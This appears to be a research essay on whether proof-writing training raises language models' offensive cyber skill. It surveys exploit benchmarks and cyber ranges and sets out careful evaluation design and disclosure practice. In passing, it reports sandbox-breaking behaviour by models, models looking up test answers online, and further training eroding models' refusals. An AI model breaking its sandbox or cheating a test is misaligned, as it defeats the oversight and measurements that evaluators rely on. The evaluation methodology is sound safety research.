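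The plans for future work are similar. Bakšys and colleagues want benchmarks for writing complete specifications and programs, better rewards for reinforcement learning, and agents that work with a verifier. The paper by He and colleagues calls for a search that uses less compute and handles longer proofs, possibly with a frontier model planning the argument and small models filling in the steps. These are sensible priorities for building a better prover, and they suggest that security testing was not among the researchers' goals, which is a more ordinary explanation than a decision to avoid it.

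### Proof writing as a defence

Developers describe verification as defensive. Bakšys and colleagues say verified software eliminates entire classes of bugs by construction. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that finding and fixing bugs has inherent limits, even with advanced AI, whereas a proof rules out every attack that would violate the proven properties. Anthropic argues along similar lines that standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient.

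The link between this defensive argument and the missing tests is an inference. A team that sees its model as a tool for removing vulnerabilities may think it irrelevant to test how well the model attacks software. But the defensive argument is about proofs, and any risk would come from the model that writes them. Although a finished proof cannot be used to attack the program it covers, a model that has learned to follow code more closely might be able to attack other programs.

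A defensive purpose doesn't rule out offensive testing either. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which carried out the company's verification project, also studies how well Claude attacks software. The project's announcement links to the company's exploit evaluations in its first sentence. Claude is a general-purpose model, so this example doesn't fill a gap in the table.

Some of the academic work also has funders with an interest in security. Wilf and colleagues acknowledge support from the US defence research agency DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a security initiative at Carnegie Mellon. The paper does not mention any request from these funders for a security test of the model.

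### Tests of the base model

Security tests of a base model are weak evidence about the version trained on proofs, and none of the developers appears to argue that they cover it. A small amount of further training can make a base model's score out of date. Zhuo and colleagues raised their models' scores with only a few hundred training examples, though these came from security challenges, and proof data might do much less.

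Skill could also fall, as it did on real Verus systems after training on the SAFE dataset. A security test of the base model could therefore overstate or understate the trained version's skill. Further training might also change how readily a model refuses to help with an attack, which is separate from skill.

Published baselines are still useful for deciding what to test. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, without additional training, on their hacking challenges, and Di and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size on Verus proofs. Running the same challenges on Di and colleagues' trained model would be an easy first check, provided the starting model was identical and both versions used the same tools.

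The assumption is much safer for WybeCoder and AxDafny, because they don't change their models' weights. A cyber test of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 applies to the model inside WybeCoder, and a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro applies to the one inside AxDafny. The added tools could still make either system better or worse at finding bugs than the model alone.

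## General-purpose models tested on both proofs and cyber offence

The public results that cover both proofs and cyber offence come from general-purpose models, but different groups test the two skills. AI companies and government testers measure offensive skill around a model's release, while most proof scores come from academics who pick whichever model suits their project. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports four tests of offensive skill, but its table of contents lists no benchmark of machine-checked proofs. Comparing the two skills therefore requires matching results by model name.

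Model names can make cyber test results misleading. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards, and on most interfaces it hands flagged security requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a cyber test of Fable would mostly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs its tests on Mythos with the safeguards off. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a similar confusion over Mythos Preview. Some evaluators tested an early checkpoint that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while others tested the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April.

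### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

*CyberGym* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the main task, the agent gets a description of one vulnerability and the project's code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The agent passes if the input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

Suppose a project contained a C version of the faulty `FirstIndex`. The description might mention a read past the end of an array when the value is absent, and the agent would have to find an input to the whole program that triggers this read. This is the proof-of-concept stage, between discovery and exploitation. The description already identifies the flaw, and the agent doesn't have to gain anything by triggering it. CyberGym also has a harder setting in which the agent looks for vulnerabilities without a description.

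When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best scores on the main task were under 20%. Tech Jack Solutions, a site that collects published scores, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which makes 95% the highest realistic score. By that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about 87% of the solvable tasks (83.1 / 95).

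Epoch AI suspects that even this correction is too small. The prompt is not very clear that the agent must trigger the flaw described, and frontier models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system cards because the scores are too close to the maximum.

The size of the rise is a little uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions warns that the original paper used a subset of 300 tasks, whereas Anthropic ran all 1,507. The site also lists 67% for Opus 4.8, below the 74% that Epoch AI gives for the older Opus 4.6, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups. But such differences cannot explain a gain of more than 60 points.

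A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers more steps. In each of its 920 tasks, the agent has to find a vulnerability in a real codebase, write an input that triggers it, and patch it.

### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges, which CTF-Dojo used for training, also serve as tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of these challenges at four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The model passes a challenge by recovering the hidden text. AISI reports how often a single attempt succeeds.

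OpenAI's headline number on its own set of professional-level challenges is more generous. The company runs 16 attempts at each challenge and reports how often at least one attempt in 12 succeeds. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 12 is

1 − (1 − p)¹²

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score about 72% this way. OpenAI's results therefore can't be compared directly with AISI's, just as a verification rate after 100 attempts can't be compared with a rate after one.

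A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. The agent starts with access to the network and an objective, such as taking over all of it. It has to find and carry out a chain of steps by itself, and AISI scores the average number of steps completed. AISI has two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In May 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, from ARY News, quotes AISI as saying that no model had done so before.

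OpenAI has 15 cyber ranges of its own. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, is similar but gives no credit for partial runs. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

Proof training would probably help less on cyber ranges than on other cyber tests. Some of OpenAI's ranges depend on misconfigured machines, and an agent attacking a network spends much of its effort exploring, planning and keeping track of what it has tried.

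### Discovery and exploitation at the frontier

In early 2026, Anthropic found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the full ability of Mythos Preview. Two harder ones appeared soon afterwards. ExploitGym contains 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in the same JavaScript engine and gives partial credit. A model can collect up to 16 flags, starting with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program and ending with running arbitrary code. Mythos 5.1 collected an average of 11.8 flags in the standard set-up. Across that set-up and a second one, it produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs.

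Anthropic also has two internal tests that show discovery and exploitation separately. In the first, the model gets one of about 830 entry points into fully patched open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz collection, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns a fifth of the marks for a memory-safety crash and full marks for taking control of the program. In the second, the model has to turn one of the crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 into a working exploit, with Firefox's usual outer layers of defence switched off.

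| Test and outcome | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found at least a crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The three models are equally good at finding crashes but differ greatly in their ability to exploit them. This is good evidence that one skill can vary without the other in current models. A researcher who looked only at the first row would see no change between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

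The first row may be flat partly because the models have reached a ceiling. If a fifth of the entry points lead to nothing the models can crash within the limits of the test, no model could score above 80%. Other results suggest that discovery is still improving. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told the same outlet that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1 on Firefox. Rediscovery is an imperfect test, though, because a model may have read about a published vulnerability during training.

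In June 2026, the best models were already close to the maximum score on every public benchmark Epoch AI could find for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Epoch AI combined about fifteen other cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

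For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI had to rely on real-world evidence. After Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computation. In curl, a heavily audited networking library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, which was low-severity, and raised four false alarms.

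### Proof and cyber results for the same models

Most of the proof results in the table below come from projects described earlier. The row for Opus 4.6 uses *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean. Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's coding agent, produced an accepted answer for 55 of 78 tasks, as did GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent.

The last row is about mathematics. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, confirmed that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed the first full formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reported that it took 11 days and 13 million lines. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had done it in 30 hours. That is almost nine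 times as fast, but the second attempt may have had more agents or better tools, so the speed-up does not measure the model alone.

| Model | Proof result | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% of the functions in VeruSAGE-Bench | 51% on CyberGym |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Failed on one seL4 theorem | 0% on CyScenarioBench |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 of 78 Lean tasks | 74% on CyberGym |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6% of LCB-Pro-Dafny in one attempt | About three months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index |
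| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18,898 theorems and lemmas about Python's functions | 81.3% of published vulnerabilities rediscovered |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | 89.6% of published vulnerabilities rediscovered |

Newer models in the table have better cyber results and more ambitious proof projects. But no two rows use the same proof test, so it's impossible to calculate even a rough correlation. The Gemini row is especially weak evidence because it covers only one theorem. Gemini 3.1 Pro has much better proof results, but the 0% result came from a different version.

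Other published scores would not do much to fill the gaps, because proof scores depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of held-out DafnyBench programs when it could run the verifier and revise. On part of *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competition problems, it solved 1.88% of the end-to-end tasks with one attempt each. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that figure and gives the best published score on the same part as 5.51%, by GPT-5.5.

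Rankings within a single study are more trustworthy, and one small case bears on the question. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied on the Lean tasks, but in Category Labs' trials GPT-5.4 found a design bug in an ordinary review, while Opus 4.6 missed it until it attempted a proof. This was only one bug, and the company that chose it already knew the answer.

Breen and colleagues ranked Google and OpenAI models by running them in the same proof agent. After 15 rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 7.4 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort and 3.8 points ahead at medium effort. A cyber comparison of these two versions, with equal tools and budgets, would be a useful addition to the table.

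### Why both scores would rise anyway

General progress would raise both scores even if the two skills were separate, and a simple model shows how strong the resulting correlation could be. Suppose a model's proof score *P* and cyber score *C* both depend on its general ability *G*, plus a part that is specific to each task:

P = G + u

C = G + v

Let *u* and *v* be completely unrelated to each other and to *G*, with equal variance. The correlation between the two scores across models is then

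Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(u))

If general ability has four times the variance of each specific part, the correlation is 4 / 5, or 0.8, even though proof training that raises only *u* would not raise *C*. General ability varied greatly between 2024 and 2026, so the correlation should be high whether or not the specific skills overlap.

*G* has several components, and they all changed together. Larger models remember more, which helps them recall both lemma names and documented kinds of bug. Models that are better at coding write fewer programs that fail to compile, whether the program is a Verus proof or an input generator. Later models have also had more training as agents that use tools for hours.

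Direct evidence shows that persistence, one product of such training, raises scores on both proofs and cyber offence. In ExploitBench's second set-up, the software prompts the model to keep trying whenever it stops early without a full exploit. This raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 flags to 12.61 without changing the model's knowledge of security. Ma and colleagues' model likewise solved more Dafny tasks partly because it stopped giving up after a failed submission.

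Adjusting for general ability is difficult because *G* can't be observed directly. A researcher would have to estimate it from other benchmarks, and most of the relevant ones involve code. If proof training improved a model's understanding of code, and this in turn improved its attacks, adjusting for coding scores would remove the effect the researcher was looking for. Some of the false correlation would remain if coding scores were a poor measure of *G*.

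Another approach is to compare models of similar general ability that differ in one of the two skills. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly fit this description. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes them as comparable on many evaluations, yet Opus 5 produced far fewer working exploits. If the two were equally good at proofs, proof skill could not explain why Mythos 5 is better at developing exploits. A limited search found no proof benchmark with results for both models.

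### Anthropic's account of where the skill came from

Tan repeats Anthropic's own claim that Mythos Preview's cyber ability emerged without explicit security training. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the company credits general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The hope that proof training could have a similar effect rests partly on this claim.

There is strong evidence that the skill is real. Besides the Firefox exploits, it includes a test on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, reported by Artificial Intelligence Pulse, in which Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third of five severity levels only once and never went higher. Results from AISI, which is outside the company, on its own cyber ranges also indicate that the skill is real.

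These results measure the size of the jump but not its cause. The evidence for the cause is mainly Anthropic's own statement, which deserves weight because the company knows what it trained on, but is narrower than it may sound. A model with no explicit security training can still have read an enormous number of bug reports and exploit write-ups on the public internet. It may also have fixed many security flaws while practising ordinary programming. Ptacek's explanation, that models have absorbed all the documented classes of bug, is consistent with the statement.

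Anthropic could have tested whether general improvements were enough by training a second model with security material removed and comparing the two. Opus 5 is the closest to such a model. According to thezvi, it is weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If that is right, offensive skill depends on what goes into the training as well as on general ability, at least in these later models.

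Opus 5 found crashes in OSS-Fuzz projects as often as Mythos 5 did, and fell behind only at exploitation. Discovery may therefore come with general coding skill, while exploitation needs something more. This would agree with the earlier argument that proof training is more likely to help with discovery than with exploitation.

But a difference in general capability may confound the comparison. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, so it may well be a smaller model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. If Opus 5 is slightly weaker in general, the gap could be clearest on the hardest tasks, and producing an exploit is harder than producing a crash.

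In its statement, Anthropic also lists three general abilities without saying how much each contributed, and writing proofs is not one of them. If autonomy contributed most, long agent tasks of any kind might have produced the same jump.

### CryptoFormalEval: finding flaws with a formal tool

*CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi et al., 2024), an early benchmark, combines both skills in a single task, which avoids the need to match separate scores. It tests whether models can find flaws in cryptographic protocols with the help of Tamarin, a prover built for this purpose. A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages, such as the one two computers exchange to agree on a secret key. Flaws in protocols can go unnoticed for years, as logical errors in the well-known Needham–Schroeder authentication protocols did after their publication.

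The benchmark has 15 new protocols, each with one security property that it fails to satisfy. GPT-4 drafted them and the researchers selected and checked them by hand, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each task has four steps:

1. The model receives the protocol in a simple notation for messages between two parties, together with the violated property.
2. It translates both into Tamarin's language. A converter can help with the protocol but not with the property.
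3. It runs Tamarin, which searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property. The search may never finish, in which case the model can add helper lemmas to guide it.
4. It translates the result back into the original notation, and a check confirms that the attack works against the protocol as given.

The fourth step matters because a mistake in translation could produce an attack on a different protocol. Tamarin treats encryption as unbreakable without the key, as the quantum part of the Signal proof did. If the translation is right, any attack Tamarin reports is genuine within that idealised model.

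Curaba and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on a subset of the protocols, with at most 20 model calls per run. They reported observations instead of success rates, and graded the results by hand because the automatic checker was unfinished. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did best. The models struggled most often with Tamarin's unusual syntax. OpenAI's o1-preview showed a good theoretical grasp of protocol security but often failed to write correct Tamarin code. The Claude models repeatedly tried to repair the flawed protocol when the task was to break it.

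The task needed both skills, but the result depended mostly on writing correct Tamarin code. A model that identified the flaw but wrote bad Tamarin code would fail, and a proof-trained model might do better only because it made fewer syntax errors. The models were also told in advance that every protocol had a flaw and which property it violated. In DafnyBench, by contrast, a model does best by treating every program as correct. Neither set-up tests whether a model can determine if a flaw exists.

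Two later benchmarks each cover half of this task. Tan's Dalek-Bench tests only Lean proofs about a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and early results on it are weak. CyberGym-E2E tests finding and triggering flaws in real code, without formal tools.

The Signal project is the closest successor to CryptoFormalEval, because its agents also used a formal tool to show that flawed versions violated a security property. They worked on the compiled code of a messaging app, whereas CryptoFormalEval, two years earlier, had used small invented protocols. Category Labs took a similar approach to ordinary software by asking for a counterexample. As in CryptoFormalEval, though, both teams knew in advance that there was a flaw to find.

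## What the missing evaluations would need to measure

Scores for different models cannot show what proof training does to offensive security skill, because the models also differ in general ability. The missing experiment has to measure a change within a single model. Let S be the share of security tasks of some kind that a model would solve on average. The total effect of proof training is

S(after proof training) − S(before training)

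and the part that comes from proofs in particular is

S(after proof training) − S(after equal training on something else)

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the training's total effect on offensive skill, since an attacker benefits just as much if the new skill came from general coding practice. To find out whether proving and attacking share a skill, a researcher needs to compare that effect with the effect of other training.

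*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, advises testers to define exactly what they want to measure before they run any tests. It also recommends preregistration, or agreeing on the method before collecting data. Otherwise, because a security test produces many scores, a researcher could choose among them afterwards and find support for almost any conclusion.

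### Control arms

Tan reports that general improvements in handling code produced Mythos Preview's security skill. If so, practice with any kind of code might improve a model's security scores, and comparing scores before and after proof training would not show whether the proofs caused the gain. One control arm should therefore train on ordinary code. Another, trained on informal mathematics, would show whether practice at careful reasoning is enough to improve the scores without code or a proof checker.

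| Security score of the proof-trained model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Above the original model, level with the ordinary-code arm | Practice with code |
| Above the original model, level with the informal-mathematics arm | Practice at reasoning |
| Above the original model and both control arms | Something specific to formal proofs |
| Below the original model | Training damaged an ability the test needs |

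The arms must also get equal amounts of training. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) starts its reinforcement learning runs from the same fine-tuned model and gives them the same tasks and the same number of attempts and weight updates. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a control arm with random extra rewards in the same range as the real ones. The random rewards did not reproduce the gains, so the content of the reward mattered.

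Those control arms, like the pass-or-fail arm of Ma and colleagues, keep the subject of the training fixed and change only the reward. When the subject changes, the arms can't be matched in every other respect. A Dafny task and a Python task differ in length and difficulty, and a model that fails nearly every Dafny task at first may learn little from the same number of attempts. Bayer and colleagues matched the number of C programs in their two arms, but probably not the amount of text, since one arm's data included analysis traces and the other's contained only code. Ordinary code also includes fixes for security bugs, from which the control model could learn about vulnerabilities, and this could make proofs look less useful than they are.

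A model's score also varies with the random seed used in training, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). With one trained model per arm, researchers cannot separate the effect of the subject from the luck of a particular run, however many security tasks they use. Wilf and colleagues used five seeds per arm, which is a better standard.

### Separate scores

The International Network advises testers to measure the components of a skill separately. In the C experiment by Bayer and colleagues, overall accuracy rose by only 2.7 percentage points, although detection of violations improved greatly and confirmation of properties that hold got worse.

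*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol for security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. It did worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit and on a test that combines finding vulnerabilities with writing reports about them. OpenAI believes the model's shorter, less detailed reports caused the lower score on the combined test. A score for finding vulnerabilities should therefore exclude the quality of the writing.

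The evaluations would need to score vulnerability discovery and exploitation separately, because proof training seems more likely to help with discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that two of the GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. A test that gives credit only for complete attacks would not detect an improvement in discovery.

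The discovery test also needs programs without a known flaw, because a model that always reported a flaw would score well on a collection of only vulnerable programs. The competition collection that Bayer and colleagues used has the opposite imbalance. The stated property holds for about 80% of its programs, so a model that always answered "holds" would score 80%. They balanced their test set to prevent this. Real software may also contain flaws nobody has found yet, so testers would have to check some apparent false alarms by hand.

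The evaluations would also need to score models separately on source code and compiled programs. Training in Dafny, Verus or Lean exposes a model to source code with informative names, types and specifications, most of which disappear when a program is compiled. This training could make a model better at reading source code but no better at reading machine code. Training on machine-code proofs, like those Claude wrote for the 123 libraries, might improve only its reading of machine code.

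*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) calls for finer-grained benchmarks and divides an attack into seven steps. A first study of proof training could leave out the steps that have little to do with understanding a program, such as keeping control of a compromised machine.

### Refusals that look like inability

A model that refuses a security task scores zero, the same as a model that cannot do it. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests involving advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%. These rates do not measure skill alone, since Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on two of the four skill tests.

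Turning off a company's external safeguards may not stop a model from refusing. Without OpenAI's system-level guardrails, Sol still completed only 2.0% of the requests, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself.

Proof training could change how often a model refuses even if nobody intends it to. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, note that further training can weaken a model's safety training. Suppose the original model refuses a fifth of the tasks and solves a quarter of the rest. Its score is

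0.8 × 25% = 20%

If proof training stopped the refusals but added no skill, the score would still rise to 25%.

The International Network advises testers to record whether safeguards were on and to read transcripts for refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and tool-use faults in a review of 6,390 transcripts. Publishing the refusal rate beside the success rate would show where refusals could have lowered a model's score. Dropping each model's refused tasks would not fully correct for this, because a model may refuse the hardest ones. Comparing the arms only on tasks that all of them attempted would be fairer.

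### Unequal conditions and lost abilities

Zhuo and colleagues ran their models on hacking challenges in the same agent software, with the same limit of 40 turns. Models given the same number of turns may still differ in effort. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol. On ExploitBench, Sol led with 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600. Testing with only one limit could make a difference in efficiency look like a difference in skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes using the maximum reasoning effort in capability tests to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do.

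Identical prompts can also be unfair, since a prompt that suits one model may understate another's skill. Testers can adapt the prompt to each arm if they spend the same effort on each and measure the final result on tasks they didn't use to adapt the prompts. The International Network considers mixing these two sets of tasks one of the most serious common mistakes. For the same reason, researchers should choose which version of the trained model to test without looking at its security scores.

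Narrow training can also damage general abilities, as fine-tuning on finished proofs may have done to Ma and colleagues' model. Each arm therefore needs a test of ordinary coding and tool use alongside the security tests. If a proof-trained model got worse at using tools while its security score stayed the same, that would not show that proof training has no effect on security skill, because the model might have become better at spotting flaws and worse at acting on them.

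### Vulnerabilities the model has already seen

Most benchmarks of real vulnerabilities use flaws that are already public, often along with their fixes, so the original model may have memorised some of them. This can hide a difference between the arms, because tasks that every arm solves from memory leave no room for improvement. It cannot by itself explain a difference, since all the arms start from the same weights.

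New training data is a more serious threat. The ordinary-code arm's training data might, for instance, include a later version of a test project with the vulnerability fixed. To address this, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* reports separate results for tasks used in training, new tasks from the same projects, and tasks from projects left out of training. Zhuo and colleagues removed three training challenges that also appeared in their tests.

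He et al. checked their seL4 system for memorisation by comparing its proofs with the published ones. The similarity was low and fell as proofs got longer. That check would be less useful for exploits, because independent attackers may write similar exploits when a flaw can be exploited in only one practical way.

A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found successes obtained this way in at least 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It identified three cases involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. These numbers are small, but researchers looking for a small effect should turn off internet access wherever the task does not need it.

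Keeping test questions private helps against both problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they have not seen. The programme will start with models that process images and text, so it does not yet provide a private security test.

### How many tasks are enough

Proof training probably has a small effect. Training directly on security challenges raised the score of Zhuo and colleagues' 8B model by 4.7 points, and proofs are much less related to the test. A useful study should therefore be able to distinguish a score of 20% from one of 25%.

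Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The latter is called 80% power. If each arm gets its own independent set of tasks, the number needed per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two scores, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many tasks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this calculation.

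Giving every arm the same tasks reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models task by task, because they tend to agree on which tasks are easy. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference on each task is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. With p at 22.5%, halfway between the two scores, this gives

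n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.225 × 0.775 / 0.05² ≈ 550

Copies of one model should agree more than unrelated models do, so the true number may be lower.

Having models attempt each task several times would also reduce the number of tasks needed. On a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that differences between tasks typically contributed less than a fifth of the variance, and the rest came from models giving different answers on different attempts. If the same were true of security tasks, five attempts per task would cut the requirement to about 200 tasks. Each model would then make 1,000 attempts instead of 550, so the evaluation would need fewer tasks but more computation.

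The table gives the smallest difference between two models' scores that existing benchmarks could detect with 80% power, assuming both models attempt the same tasks once and score near 22.5%. The combined row pools Cybench with InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, which contain high-school and university challenges.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 18.5 points |
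| InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench combined | 323 | 6.5 points |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 3.9 points |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | 3.9 points |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 3.0 points |

The calculation that suggests the three largest benchmarks are big enough assumes that their tasks are independent. CyberGym's tasks come from only 188 projects, and a model that solves one task in a project may be more likely to solve the others. Miller found that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error, which measures a score's uncertainty. In the worst case, CyberGym would be no more informative than 188 independent tasks, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 8.5 points.

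Setting tasks aside for adjusting prompts reduces the number further. The International Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of tasks for the final result, which would leave roughly 300 to 450 from CyberGym. It treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark could reserve a larger share.

Separate scores also require more tasks. Of the 323 challenges in the combined row, 84 are in reverse engineering, which usually involves working out what a compiled program does. Those 84 are enough to detect a difference of about 13 points. Testing several scores also increases the chance that one of them will differ by luck. When Chandrahas corrected for this in a published comparison of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant. With four scores, the strictest correction would raise the number of tasks needed for each score from 550 to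 about 780.

Cyber ranges provide even less data. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 6% to 51%, so ten attempts are far too few to detect a modest effect of training.

A study that finds no difference may have used a test too insensitive to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that compares a model with itself, includes changes known to have an effect, and sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no effect. Models trained on security challenges could provide the known effect, because a test that missed their improvement would probably miss a smaller one from training on proofs. With 550 shared tasks, the 95% confidence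 interval would extend about 3.5 points in each direction, so a measured difference of zero would rule out an effect of 5 points but not one of 2.

### Reporting results without publishing attacks

Researchers could publish nearly all the evidence without describing an attack. Chandrahas's software needs only a table listing each task's identifier, the model and its score. If code numbers replaced the task names, outsiders could repeat the statistical analysis without learning which flaws the models exploited. Researchers could also publish refusal rates, limits on attempts, and broad types of flaw.

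Models tested on real software may also discover new vulnerabilities. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's developers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw. OpenAI followed this practice with flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found. It described one in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Google had fixed, but gave only counts and general types for others still in disclosure, such as three critical vulnerabilities in "a popular database".

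Full transcripts are harder to handle because, in a security test, they may contain working exploits. The International Network advises testers to keep complete records of what a model received and produced. Researchers could keep these records private and let independent reviewers inspect them. Other readers would then have to trust the reviewers on whether a failure was really a refusal, which is a real but acceptable drawback.

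Publishing an overall figure for how much proof training improves exploitation would add little risk. A large improvement could interest attackers, but they can already train a model directly on security challenges, as Zhuo and colleagues did.

### Whether small models are worth testing

Most verification-trained models are small, and there is a good case against testing the smallest ones. If a model scores near zero before this training, its score has little room to fall, and improvements are hard to detect. Distinguishing a score of 2% from one of 3%, a 50% relative increase, would take about 1,900 tasks attempted by both models, which is more than CyberGym contains.

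The direct danger is also low. Guo and colleagues assess AI by its marginal risk, the threat it adds to what attackers could already do. An attacker who can download a stronger general-purpose model gains little from a 3B model that writes Verus proofs. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues counter this kind of reassurance by arguing that attackers can tolerate repeated failure, so even low success rates may be profitable at scale. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a low score, but it applies here only if the small model achieves each success more cheaply than the alternatives.

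Training the extra arms would take fairly little compute, judging by the short training runs of Bayer and colleagues and Wilf and colleagues. Preparing hacking challenges has also become easier. Zhuo and colleagues report that an expert can take an hour to set one up by hand, while their automated system takes half a second on average. They also report that 650 of the system's 658 challenges passed every reliability check.

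Running the tests would cost more. Five versions of each of the three trained arms, plus the original model, make 16, and scoring each model once on 550 tasks would take 8,800 attempts. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with limited resources should prioritise.

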